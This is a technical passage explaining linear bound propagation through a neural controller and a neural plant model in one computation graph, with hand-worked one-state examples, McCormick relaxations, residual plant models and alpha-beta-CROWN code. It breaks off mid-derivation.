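# Linear bound propagation through a neural controller and a neural plant model joined in one computation graph

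## Controllers and plant models that are both neural networks

A feedback controller controls a machine, such as an aircraft, a car or a pendulum, based on its current condition. Control engineers call the machine the plant. The state x is a short list of numbers, such as position, angle and speed, that describes the plant's condition at a given moment. The controller π maps the state to a control input, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, and the plant moves to a new state. Both π and the plant model can be neural networks. The plant model is then a dynamics network f, which replaces the equations of motion and is trained on data to predict the next state from the current state and the control input.

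Time advances in discrete steps. In one step the controller computes π(x), the plant model receives both x and π(x), and the next state is

g(x) = f(x, π(x)).

This function g is the closed-loop map in the notation of *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Applying g repeatedly simulates the loop. A proof about g concerns the plant model, so if the dynamics network mispredicts the real plant, the proof applies to the real plant only with a separate bound on the prediction error.

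Engineers rarely know the initial state exactly, so they analyze a set of initial states. The reachable set after a given number of steps contains every state the loop can then be in, starting from any state in the initial set. If none of the reachable sets touch an obstacle, the modelled loop never hits it.

Simulation cannot establish this, because each run checks one initial state and even a small region of states contains infinitely many. Sampling on a grid leaves gaps and soon becomes infeasible in high dimensions. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, point out that allowing two values for each pixel of a 784-pixel image gives 2^784 images to test. A network's output can also change sharply between samples. Networks are usually built from rectified linear units, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and three of these are enough to produce a spike.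 The function [ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − w) + ReLU(x − 2w)]/w rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within an interval of length 2w, where w > 0 can be arbitrarily small.

Searching for failures with gradients works better than blind sampling but can still miss them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems with counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard for such searches to find.

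Computing the reachable set exactly is hard for a different reason: the number of cases can grow exponentially. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a ReLU network is linear wherever the on/off pattern of its units stays fixed. If k units can switch, an exact method may have to examine as many as 2^k patterns. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that finding the smallest input change that fools a ReLU network is NP-complete, and that the exact solver Reluplex could need several hours for a single query on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Tools have improved a great deal since then, and the 2026 competition allowed about two minutes per query on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size. Every known method still takes exponential time in the worst case, and a controller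 joined to a dynamics network has more units than either network alone.

Verifiers therefore compute a sound over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If this larger set misses the obstacle, so does the reachable set. If it touches the obstacle, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie entirely outside the reachable set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses the standard description of such methods as sound but incomplete, meaning that they never certify a false property but may return "unknown" for a true one. How often they do so depends on how much the over-approximation adds to the reachable set.

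### One graph, two paths for the state

A computation graph is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are elementary operations and whose edges carry their results. The tutorial's toy example is ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which has four operator nodes: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, and add 3. A feedback loop is a cycle in time, but a single step of it contains no cycle because it only maps the current state to the next one.

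In the graph of g, the state reaches the dynamics network both through the controller, as a control input, and directly, along a skip connection. The two effects on the next state often oppose each other because a stabilizing controller counteracts the plant's own motion, and a good bounding method has to account for this.

Interval arithmetic, the sound method that needs the least computation, ignores the control input's dependence on the state. It starts from a box, which gives an independent interval for each coordinate, and propagates the intervals through the graph. Addition turns [a, b] and [c, d] into [a + c, b + d], and ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Suppose that the state is a single number x in [−1, 1], the controller outputs −0.5x, and the plant adds the control input to the state. The next state is 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but interval arithmetic adds [−1,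 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and returns [−1.5, 1.5]. The computed interval grows by half at every step even though the true state halves, so after ten steps the interval reaches ±57.7, while every true state is within 0.001 of zero.

The addition used only the two ranges, not the fact that both came from the same x. Linear expressions preserve this dependence, so x + (−0.5x) simplifies to 0.5x before any numbers are substituted. CROWN-family verifiers therefore carry linear expressions through the whole graph.

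### Linear relaxation and concretization

Expressions stay linear only as long as the operations are linear. At a nonlinear operation the verifier substitutes a linear relaxation: one linear function that lies below the operation and one that lies above it, everywhere on the operation's input range. For a ReLU with input z in [l, u] there are three cases. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU equals z, and if u ≤ 0 it equals 0; both are linear already, and nothing is lost. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the relaxation is

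αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α in [0, 1].

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the ReLU is convex, it never rises above that line. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope between 0 and 1 keeps it below the ReLU on both sides.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). This gap is 1 on [−2, 2], 0.5 on [−1, 1], and under 0.1 on [−0.1, 2]. Input ranges that are narrower or barely cross zero therefore give better relaxations, which is why splitting the set of initial states tightens the result.

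Soundness does not depend on α, so a verifier may choose it freely. DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, considers only α = 0 and α = 1 and picks the value that leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which is 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. Later tools tune α by gradient steps.

Other operations have their own relaxations. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) needs no approximation. For a sine, the verifier combines tangents with secants, and for a product of two variables it uses planes called McCormick envelopes. A plant given by physical formulas usually needs several of these relaxations, while a ReLU dynamics network needs only the ReLU rule. Ladner and colleagues report that, for the competition benchmark LSNC-ReLU, the alpha-beta-CROWN team trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate the motion of a two-dimensional quadrotor so that the problem contained no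 trigonometric functions.

Backward bound propagation substitutes these relaxations one after another, from the output back to the input, until two linear functions of the state alone enclose the output. Concretization then turns them into numbers. Over a box with l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i, the worst case of a linear function separates by coordinate:

min (a·x + b) = Σ over a_i ≥ 0 of a_i l_i + Σ over a_i < 0 of a_i u_i + b.

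Over a box, the linear function a·x + b reaches its minimum when each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. The maximum uses the opposite ends. If the box has centre c and half-widths r_i, the two values are a·c + b ± Σ|a_i| r_i. Computing them takes one pass over the coefficients and is exact for the linear function, so any excess in a single output's bound comes from the relaxations. Storing the next state as a box adds further excess, since the box may have corners that no trajectory reaches.

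Part of the small network with which Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly shows both steps. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and one of its inner values is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic bounds the sum by 2 + 2 = 4. The upper line on [−2, 2] is 0.5z + 1. Adding the two upper lines gives

0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2.

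The x₂ terms cancel, and concretization gives an upper bound of 3, compared with a true maximum of 2. The linear bound removes half of the interval method's excess, and the other half comes from relaxing two unstable neurons.

Relaxing a neuron requires a range for its input, and these ranges inside the graph are called intermediate bounds. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to compute them. A verifier can treat each inner node as if it were the output and run the full backward computation for it, which gives tight bounds but takes a lot of computation. Or it can compute the inner ranges with a faster method, such as interval arithmetic, and run the backward pass only for the final output. In a closed loop, the first layer of the dynamics network mixes the state with the control input. Interval arithmetic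 ignores the dependence between the two, so every later relaxation uses wider ranges.

### From CROWN to the present tools

Zhang and colleagues' 2018 method, CROWN, propagated linear bounds through feed-forward networks with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and other activations. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, handled only ReLUs and forced the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. CROWN let the slopes differ and improved the certified bounds by up to 26%. It could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepPoly, published in January 2019, used much the same linear bounds, but its designers arrived at them through program analysis and explicitly accounted for floating-point rounding.

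These methods assumed a chain of layers, so researchers had to derive the bounds for other architectures by hand. In 2020, Xu, Shi and colleagues automated this with auto_LiRPA, which applies the backward computation to any computation graph. This was the key step for closed loops, because the graph of g is not a chain.

The next advances tightened the bounds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced the method now known as alpha-CROWN, which optimizes the lower slopes. They used it inside branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones, bounds each, and splits again those that remain undecided. Each split fixed an unstable neuron as on or off. This ran around 30 times faster than a basic branch and bound with linear programming, but plain bound propagation could not make full use of the split conditions. For example, the condition x − y ≥ 0 did not narrow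 the computed range of x + y. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, added the conditions to the propagation through Lagrange multipliers. These are non-negative parameters that can be tuned by gradient steps, and the bound is valid whatever their values. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended branching from ReLUs to other nonlinear operations, including some that occur in physical formulas.

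The library auto_LiRPA takes a function written as a forward computation in PyTorch, a machine learning framework, and computes bounds for any node of the resulting graph. It offers interval, forward and backward methods, along with the alpha and beta refinements. The bounds are differentiable, so a training procedure can use them to make a network easier to verify.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN adds search to auto_LiRPA. Li and colleagues describe its usual pipeline for control problems: it looks for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and then runs branch and bound on the input box, processing tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when it runs out of time. For reachability analysis, it can return a box around the next state instead of a yes or no. It supports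 only certain operations and requires the input set to be a box, so users have to rewrite conditions on curved regions before checking them. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates an interface for calling it from MATLAB.

alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 competition, whose organizers presented the results in July. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, list it as the winner of every edition from 2021 to 2025 as well. The lead has become narrow:

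| Tool | Regular track | Extended track | Instances solved, regular track |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 600.0 | 3164 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 574.0 | 3108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 478.0 | 2679 |

On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share. Ladner and colleagues attribute the top results to the same method, linear bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound. They also counted one answer from alpha-beta-CROWN as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Even when an algorithm is sound, the correctness of its results depends on its code and arithmetic. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, while the networks run in floating point.

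The ranking is only indirect evidence about feedback loops, since many of the benchmarks are image classifiers. Two benchmarks contain whole loops. LSNC-ReLU combines a neural controller with the learned quadrotor model, and the task is to prove that the system is stable. Cersyve covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Its designers merged the dynamics, controller and safety condition into one network, which a verifier can treat like any other.

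## A one-state loop worked by hand: bounds through the whole graph

A loop with one state variable and two ReLUs is small enough to bound by hand. Let the state x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller network has one hidden neuron and outputs

u = −ReLU(x),

so it pushes the state down when x is positive and does nothing when x is negative. The dynamics network also has one hidden neuron and predicts

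next state = x + u/2 + ReLU(x + u).

The formula for the next state simplifies on each side of zero. If x ≥ 0, then u = −x, the sum x + u is 0, and the next state is x/2. If x < 0, then u = 0 and ReLU(x) = 0, so the next state is x. The true range of the next state is therefore [−1, 0.5]. The sum x + u is never positive, so the plant's ReLU outputs 0 for every state in the set.

Now suppose that a verifier bounds the controller by itself and passes only the interval [−1, 0] for u on to the plant model. Interval arithmetic then gives

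x + u ∈ [−2, 1]

ReLU(x + u) ∈ [0, 1]

x + u/2 ∈ [−1.5, 1]

next state ∈ [−1.5, 2].

The lower end combines x = −1 with u = −1, but the controller outputs 0 at x = −1. The upper end combines x = 1 with u = 0, but the controller outputs −1 at x = 1. All of the excess comes from reducing the control to an interval. A better analysis of the dynamics network would not help, because the next state takes every value from −1.5 to 2 when x and u vary independently over their intervals. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan point out in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) that this approach essentially treats the controller as an adversary. The bound has to hold even if the controller outputs the worst control in its range at every state.

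### The backward algorithm

To keep the link between x and u, auto_LiRPA works on the graph of the whole loop. Its nodes are

r = ReLU(x), u = −r, z = x + u, s = ReLU(z), y = x + u/2 + s,

where y is the next state. A node's parents are the nodes whose values it uses, and its children are the nodes that use its value. The control u, for example, has one parent, r, and two children, z and y.

For an upper bound, the algorithm maintains an inequality of the form

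y ≤ Σ Aᵢhᵢ + d,

where hᵢ is the value of node i, Aᵢ is its coefficient and d is a constant. The procedure that Xu and colleagues give moves the coefficients from the output back to the input:

1. Give the output coefficient 1 and every other node coefficient 0, and set d = 0. The inequality then reads y ≤ y.
2. Pick a node whose children are all done. If its coefficient is positive, replace the node by its upper relaxation, and if its coefficient is negative, by its lower relaxation.
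3. Multiply the slopes of that relaxation by the node's coefficient and add the results to the coefficients of its parents. Multiply the constant term in the same way, add it to d, and set the node's own coefficient to 0.
4. Repeat until only the inputs have coefficients, then concretize.

A lower bound works the same way with the two relaxations swapped. The coefficient's sign determines which relaxation to use because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For example, r ≥ 0 implies −r ≤ 0, so an upper bound on −r requires a lower bound on r.

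With several state variables, the output coefficient is a row vector. A row of the identity matrix bounds one coordinate of the next state, and any other row c bounds the combination c·(next state). *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) uses one such row for each face of a polytope to bound the next state, because a polytope can exclude corners that a box would include.

To enforce the condition on children in step 2, the algorithm walks back from the output before the main pass and counts each node's children. Each time it finishes a node in the main pass, it lowers the count of each of that node's parents by one, and a parent enters the queue when its count reaches zero. In the loop worked by hand, u enters the queue only after both y and z are finished.

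Relaxing a node separately for each child would still give a valid bound, but often a looser one. For example, both terms of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] use the same node. The algorithm adds that node's coefficients, 1 and −1, to get 0, so it returns exactly 0. If it relaxed the two terms separately, with lower slope 0, the upper bound would be x/2 + 1/2, which reaches 1.

### The hand loop through the whole graph

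For r, the input range is the initial set itself, so

αx ≤ r ≤ x/2 + 1/2, for any α in [0, 1].

We set α = 0 here and at the other ReLU, which is also the value DeepPoly's rule gives on [−1, 1]. With slope 0, both lines stay within the constant bounds of interval arithmetic, so the result cannot be wider than the interval result. A lower line with slope 1 drops below zero for negative inputs, so the guarantee no longer holds.

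The range of z comes from the same algorithm, run with z as the output. Since z = x + u = x − r,

z ≤ x − 0 = x ≤ 1

z ≥ x − (x/2 + 1/2) = x/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1.

Interval arithmetic gave [−2, 1], so the lower end is better. The true range is [−1, 0], however, and the computed one still crosses zero. The plant's ReLU never switches on, but the verifier has to handle it as an unstable neuron, with the relaxation

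0 ≤ s ≤ z/2 + 1/2.

Now the main pass can run. Each row of the table shows the bounds after the algorithm has replaced one more node.

| Node replaced | Upper bound on y | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| y | x + u/2 + s | x + u/2 + s |
| s | x + u/2 + z/2 + 1/2 | x + u/2 |
| z = x + u | 3x/2 + u + 1/2 | x + u/2 |
| u = −r | 3x/2 − r + 1/2 | x − r/2 |
| r | 3x/2 + 1/2 | 3x/4 − 1/4 |
| Worst case on [−1, 1] | 2, at x = 1 | −1, at x = −1 |

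At s, the coefficient is 1, so the upper bound uses s ≤ z/2 + 1/2 and the lower bound uses s ≥ 0. Replacing z in the upper bound adds 1/2 to each of the coefficients of x and u, which already include contributions from y. At r, the coefficient is negative in both bounds, so the upper bound uses r ≥ 0 and the lower bound uses r ≤ x/2 + 1/2.

The whole-graph result is [−1, 2], compared with [−1.5, 2] for the interval on u and a true range of [−1, 0.5].

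The lower bound is now exact. Its linear function, 3x/4 − 1/4, passes through both ends of the closed-loop map's graph, (−1, −1) and (1, 0.5). Because the map bends downward at zero, no line that stays below it can be higher than this one anywhere on [−1, 1]. The coefficient 3/4 is the sum of 1 from the direct path and −1/4 from the controller.

### Why the upper bound is still 2

In the upper bound, r has coefficient −1, with −1/2 coming from each child of u. The algorithm therefore replaces r with its lower bound, which is the constant 0 when the slope is 0. This leaves no x term from the controller to offset 3x/2. Since r ≥ 0 means u ≤ 0, this is the same upper bound on u that interval arithmetic used, and the worst case again combines x = 1 with u = 0.

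The lower bound avoided this because it depends on an upper bound on r, and the upper line has slope 1/2 for any α. A positive α would bring an x term into the upper bound too, and slope optimization uses this effect. Splitting the initial set at zero would remove the relaxation of the controller.

A linear bound can be loose because of its offset as well as its slope. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) examines linear bounds that never touch the function they bound, and calls them detached. Shifting a detached bound toward the function by a constant would tighten it without changing its slope. In the hand loop, the upper line 3x/2 + 1/2 equals the true next state at x = −1, so it is not detached and its slack comes only from its slope.

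The DeepPoly example bound x₁ + 2 on ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), by contrast, is detached. Each ReLU meets its upper line only when its input is −2 or 2. On the square of inputs, x₁ + x₂ reaches those values at two opposite corners and x₁ − x₂ at the other two, so the two relaxation errors are never zero together. The gap is 1 at all four corners and at least 1 everywhere else. So x₁ + 1 is also a valid upper bound, and its maximum, 2, is the true maximum of the sum. Back-substitution cannot produce this bound because it adds the worst-case constants of the separate relaxations. In larger networks, more of these errors add up.

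### Soundness

Xu and colleagues prove that when the algorithm stops, every node except the inputs has coefficient 0, and the remaining linear functions of the inputs bound the output from below and above everywhere on the input set.

The proof works by repeated substitution, starting from the true inequality y ≤ y. Each step replaces one term Aᵢhᵢ with an expression at least as large for every input in the set, so the inequality stays true. The step also sets Aᵢ to 0, where it stays because only a node's children can add to its coefficient, and all of them are done by then. By induction from the output backward, the algorithm visits each node exactly once. The graph is finite, so the process ends with only the inputs left. The proof for the lower bound is the same with the inequalities reversed.

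This argument applies both to a plain chain and to a graph that the state enters along three edges, as x does in the loop worked by hand, because it does not assume a layered structure.

The proof assumes that each relaxation is valid, which requires correct intermediate bounds. The same theorem guarantees that these bounds are correct if the verifier computes them as the hand calculation did for z, by running the algorithm on the part of the graph that leads to the inner node. Any nonlinear nodes in this subgraph need their own ranges, but they are all closer to the input, whose range is the given box, so the recursion ends there. Li and colleagues call this recursion the simplest and tightest way to obtain intermediate bounds.

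The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes GPUPoly, a verifier that drops this assumption. It stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounds the ends outward, and allows for the network adding numbers in a different order. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations. Rounding is unlikely to matter for loops whose safety margin is large compared with the rounding errors, but a proof that ignores rounding and succeeds only narrowly deserves some suspicion.

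### Cost

A backward pass for a single output number takes about as long as computing a gradient, because both visit every edge once and do similar arithmetic. If the next state has several coordinates, the time is multiplied by the number of coordinates. This factor is small in control, where a state often has fewer than ten coordinates.

Most of the computation goes into the intermediate bounds. The full recursion takes roughly one further pass for each inner node that needs a range. Müller and colleagues count the work by layer, for a network with n layers of N neurons each. Bounding all neurons of one layer means multiplying N × N matrices through every earlier layer, and the number of operations for each earlier layer is proportional to N³. The total for the network therefore grows as n²N³.

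This gives a rough estimate of the extra work needed to join the two networks. Suppose the controller and the dynamics network each have n layers of width N. Bounding them separately takes about 2n²N³ operations, while bounding the joined graph of 2n layers takes about 4n²N³. Keeping the dependence between state and control therefore doubles the work in one step, which is a small increase compared with most ways of tightening a bound.

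Verifiers can also skip some of the work. Only an unstable neuron gains from a tighter input range, so GPUPoly runs interval arithmetic first and then back-substitutes only for the neurons that still look unstable. It proved the robustness of a 34-layer residual image classifier with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. In the hand loop the shortcut would save nothing, since interval arithmetic gives [−2, 1] for z. As it happens, the extra pass for z did not pay off either. With the range [−2, 1], the relaxation of s becomes s ≤ z/3 + 2/3, and the final upper bound is

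4x/3 − 5r/6 + 2/3 ≤ 4x/3 + 2/3 ≤ 2,

the same as before. Better intermediate bounds only start to matter here once the slopes improve.

Xu and colleagues also describe a forward mode, which carries linear bounds in terms of the inputs from node to node toward the output. The computation grows with the number of inputs, which makes this mode impractical for many image classifiers. But a control loop has only a few state variables, and one forward sweep computes all the intermediate bounds. For the one-state loop worked here, it gives the same two lines as the backward pass.

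In general it can be looser, as a small example in their appendix shows. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs. With all free lower slopes at 0, the three methods give these output ranges:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −56 | 32 |
| Forward | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward | −42 | 24.3 |

The lower bounds differ because some neurons affect the output along two paths. One first-layer neuron has coefficient −3.5 through one second-layer neuron and 2 through the other. The backward pass adds these coefficients to get −1.5 before relaxing the first-layer neuron. The forward pass bounds each second-layer neuron separately before combining them, so the 2 cannot offset the −3.5.

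### Sums, stacked vectors and products

Addition needs no relaxation. If z = x + u has coefficient A, then x and u each receive A. A subtraction z = x − u passes A to x and −A to u, and multiplication by a constant multiplies the coefficient by that constant.

Code for a dynamics network usually stacks the state and the control into one vector and feeds it to the first layer. Split that layer's weight matrix into the columns W_x that multiply the state and the columns W_u that multiply the control. The layer computes

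W_x x + W_u u + b.

A row of coefficients A on this layer's output becomes the row [AW_x, AW_u] on the stacked vector. The concatenation node splits this row into AW_x for the state and AW_u for the control. Both operations are exact. The equation z = x + u in the hand-worked loop is the simplest case, with both weights equal to 1.

Products, which occur in physical formulas when, for instance, a speed multiplies the cosine of an angle, do need a relaxation. Suppose that x lies in [l_x, h_x] and u in [l_u, h_u]. Then x − l_x and u − l_u are both non-negative, and so is their product. Expanding (x − l_x)(u − l_u) ≥ 0 gives

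xu ≥ l_u x + l_x u − l_x l_u.

The other three pairs of non-negative differences give one more lower plane and two upper planes:

xu ≥ h_u x + h_x u − h_x h_u

xu ≤ l_u x + h_x u − h_x l_u

xu ≤ h_u x + l_x u − l_x h_u.

These are the McCormick planes. Li and colleagues note that any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, and likewise for the upper planes. The backward pass uses the chosen plane like any other relaxation and passes one slope to each factor.

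The choice of plane can greatly affect the bound when both factors depend on the same state. Take x in [−1, 1] and u = −x, so that the true product −x² lies in [−1, 0]. After substitution, both lower planes reduce to the constant −1, which is the exact lower bound. The upper planes become 1 − 2x and 1 + 2x, and either one alone gives an upper bound of 3, which is worse than the 1 from interval arithmetic. Averaging the two planes with equal weights cancels the x terms and lowers the bound to 1. The weight is a free parameter, like α.

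### Cancellation across the skip connection

For a single state variable, let the final linear bound contain ax from the direct path and bx from the path through the controller, and let the initial interval have half-width ρ. Adding the coefficients first gives a term whose size is at most |a + b|ρ. If the verifier concretizes the two paths separately, it gets (|a| + |b|)ρ. The results are equal when a and b have the same sign, but when the signs are opposite, the separate calculation adds an unnecessary 2 min(|a|, |b|)ρ at each end. A stabilizing controller usually produces opposite signs, so the loss tends to be worst for stabilized loops, which engineers most want to certify.

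Jafarpour and colleagues give an example in which this loss makes a proof impossible. The plant has two state variables and runs in continuous time. The rates of change of x₁ and x₂ are

−2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂ + u,

and the controller is u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. This plant is stable even without a controller. The aim is to find a box |x₁| ≤ ξ₁, |x₂| ≤ ξ₂ that no trajectory can leave.

If the analysis retains only the range of u, no such box exists. At the boundary point (0, ξ₂), the range includes u = 3ξ₂, which the controller outputs at the opposite point (0, −ξ₂). The rate of change of x₂ would then be −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂. This is positive for a box of any size, so the state would leave the box.

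Substituting the controller into the plant before computing bounds gives −2x₁ − 5x₂ as the rate of change of x₂. A box then works whenever ξ₁/ξ₂ is between 1/2 and 5/2. The paper also describes a compromise that bounds the controller separately on each face of the box. On the face x₂ = ξ₂, this keeps the controller's dependence on x₂ but still bounds the plant's term x₁ and the controller's term −3x₁ separately. The sizes of their coefficients add up to 4, whereas the combined coefficient has size 2, so the upper limit on ξ₁/ξ₂ falls from 5/2 to 5/4.

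The plant and controller are both linear here, so there is no relaxation error, and the whole difference comes from the lost cancellation. For neural controllers, the paper's method bounds the control between two linear functions, adds their coefficients to the direct ones, and only then splits the sum by sign. The method still represents the plant with formulas, in the form of bounds on its derivatives.

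DRIP, by Everett and colleagues, also differs from its predecessors in what it relaxes. The predecessors studied backward reachability, which looks for the states that lead into a given target set, and applied CROWN only to the controller. DRIP applies CROWN to the closed-loop map as one graph, though its plant is linear and known.

The edge that carries the state past the controller exists only because the control depends on the state. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) contrasts this with open-loop control, where the control depends only on the time step and the edge disappears. For tools that accept only a chain of layers, the edge is an obstacle, and researchers have found ways to route the state through the controller's layers instead. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) uses the identity

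x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and repeats the ReLUs as often as the controller has layers. The function stays the same, but its relaxation may not. On [−1, 1], with both lower slopes at 0, the copied value has the bounds x/2 − 1/2 and x/2 + 1/2, whereas a direct edge passes on x exactly. Adding a constant that makes the value positive before the ReLU, and subtracting it again afterwards, would avoid this loss because the ReLU would then be stable.

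*BernBRS* (2026) adds one copy neuron per state variable to each hidden layer of the controller, and these neurons output their input unchanged on the given initial box. Because the plant in that case study is affine, each plant step merges with the first layer of the next controller copy. A controller with R hidden layers needs R + 1 activation layers per time step, where the extra layer clips the control input to the plant's limits. The merged network equals the loop on the whole initial box and requires no training. auto_LiRPA does not require this rewriting.

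## Plant networks that predict the change in state

Many learned plant models output the change over one time step instead of the next state. The model then adds this change to the current state:

next state = x + h·N(x, u),

where h is the length of the time step and N is a network that predicts the rate of change. This is a residual next-state model. It has the same form as Euler's method for solving differential equations, with N in place of the equations of motion.

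The residual form, in which the plant network N predicts the change in state, suits short time steps, where the state barely moves. If a position near 1 changes by 0.01 in a step, a network that outputs the next position can get within about 1% by copying its input, without learning anything about the motion. N has to predict the motion itself. In the computation graph, the residual form adds a direct path from the state to the final addition, alongside the paths through the controller and N.

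### From a PyTorch module to bounds

Li and colleagues use a residual model as the first code example in their tutorial. It has one state variable in [−1, 1], a time step of h = 0.1 and a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. The network takes only the state as input and keeps its random initial weights, so the example demonstrates the interface and says nothing about a real plant. Adding a separate controller takes a few more lines:

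```python
class ClosedLoop(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, controller, change_net, h=0.1):
        super().__init__()
        self.controller = controller
        self.change_net = change_net
        self.h = h

    def forward(self, x):                  # shape: [batch, states]
        u = self.controller(x)
        xu = torch.cat([x, u], dim=1)
        return x + self.h * self.change_net(xu)
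```

The method `forward` uses x three times, and all three uses lead back to the same input node in the graph. The user does not have to do anything else to preserve the dependence between state and control. The next lines define a box of initial states and request bounds on the next state:

```python
x = input_vars(2)
y = output_vars(2)
cfg = ConfigBuilder.from_defaults().set("bab/max_iterations", 1)
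solver = ABCrownSolver(ClosedLoop(pi, N).eval(), x, y, config=cfg)

box = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x,
    input_constraints=(x >= [-0.2, -1.0]) & (x <= [0.2, 1.0]),
)
result = solver.compute_bounds(
    constraints=box, objective=y, return_linear_bounds=True
)
```

The fields `result.lower` and `result.upper` hold one number for each state variable. Together they describe a box that contains every possible next state. Because of the last argument, the result also includes matrices and vectors with

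A_l x + b_l ≤ next state ≤ A_u x + b_u

for every x in the initial box. In a residual model, subtracting the identity matrix from A_u and dividing by h gives the slopes of the upper bound on the change. These slopes show how much of the loop's damping the bound has kept.

Setting the maximum number of iterations to 1 gives the plain CROWN bound. Otherwise the solver keeps splitting the box and refining the result for up to 360 seconds by default. A 50-step analysis that calls the solver once per step could therefore take five hours.

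The module must return a single tensor, so bounding the control input as well requires concatenating it with the next state. Each input must have a leading batch dimension that the function leaves unchanged, so a sum over state variables, for example, must run over dimension 1. Every operation must have a known relaxation. The tutorial lists supported operations including ordinary arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, common activations, minimum and maximum, matrix products, convolutions, slicing and concatenation. Hardtanh, which clips its input to a fixed range, can represent motor limits.

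Engineers often train N on standardized data, subtracting a mean from each input and dividing by a standard deviation, and then convert the network's output back to physical units. Both conversions belong inside `forward`, where they are affine maps and add no error. If the user leaves them out, the bounds apply to a different function. If the user instead passes the raw state and the standardized state to the solver as two separate inputs, the solver treats them as independent, and terms from the two paths no longer cancel.

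Batch normalization is not in the tutorial's list. After training, it uses fixed statistics, so it is also an affine map, and the user can merge it into the neighbouring linear layer. Layer normalization is harder because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input, and the verifier has to relax that division.

### Only the change needs a relaxation

Suppose that backward propagation has bounded the change in a one-state loop by two linear functions:

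a_L x + b_L ≤ N(x, π(x)) ≤ a_U x + b_U.

Multiplying by h and adding x gives

(1 + h a_L)x + h b_L ≤ next state ≤ (1 + h a_U)x + h b_U.

Multiplication by a constant and addition are both linear, so the identity path keeps a coefficient of exactly 1. All of the relaxation error comes from N, and the factor h scales it down. With h = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 between the upper and lower linear bounds on the output of N becomes a gap of 0.05 between the bounds on the next state.

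The verifier still has to add the change to the current state before concretization. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], N(x, u) = x + u and π(x) = −2x, so the change is −x and the next state is x − 0.1x = 0.9x. If the verifier computes the exact range of the change, [−1, 1], and adds 0.1 times this interval to the interval for x, it gets [−1.1, 1.1]. If it also reduces the control to an interval, the change appears to range over [−3, 3] and the next state over [−1.3, 1.3]. The table shows the results of repeating the calculation with each box as the next initial set.

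| Bounding method | Half-width after 1 step | Half-width after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for state and control | 1.3 | about 498,000 |
| Exact interval for the change | 1.1 | about 117 |
| Linear bounds through the whole graph | 0.9 | about 0.005 |

The interval methods would give loose bounds even with a shorter time step. With h = 0.01, covering the same time takes 500 steps, and using the exact interval for the change still gives a half-width of about 145.

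This N is linear, so the whole-graph bound has no relaxation error. To see how much error the loop can tolerate, let w be the width of the current box and suppose that the verifier's two lines for the change are cw apart:

−x − cw/2 ≤ N(x, π(x)) ≤ −x + cw/2.

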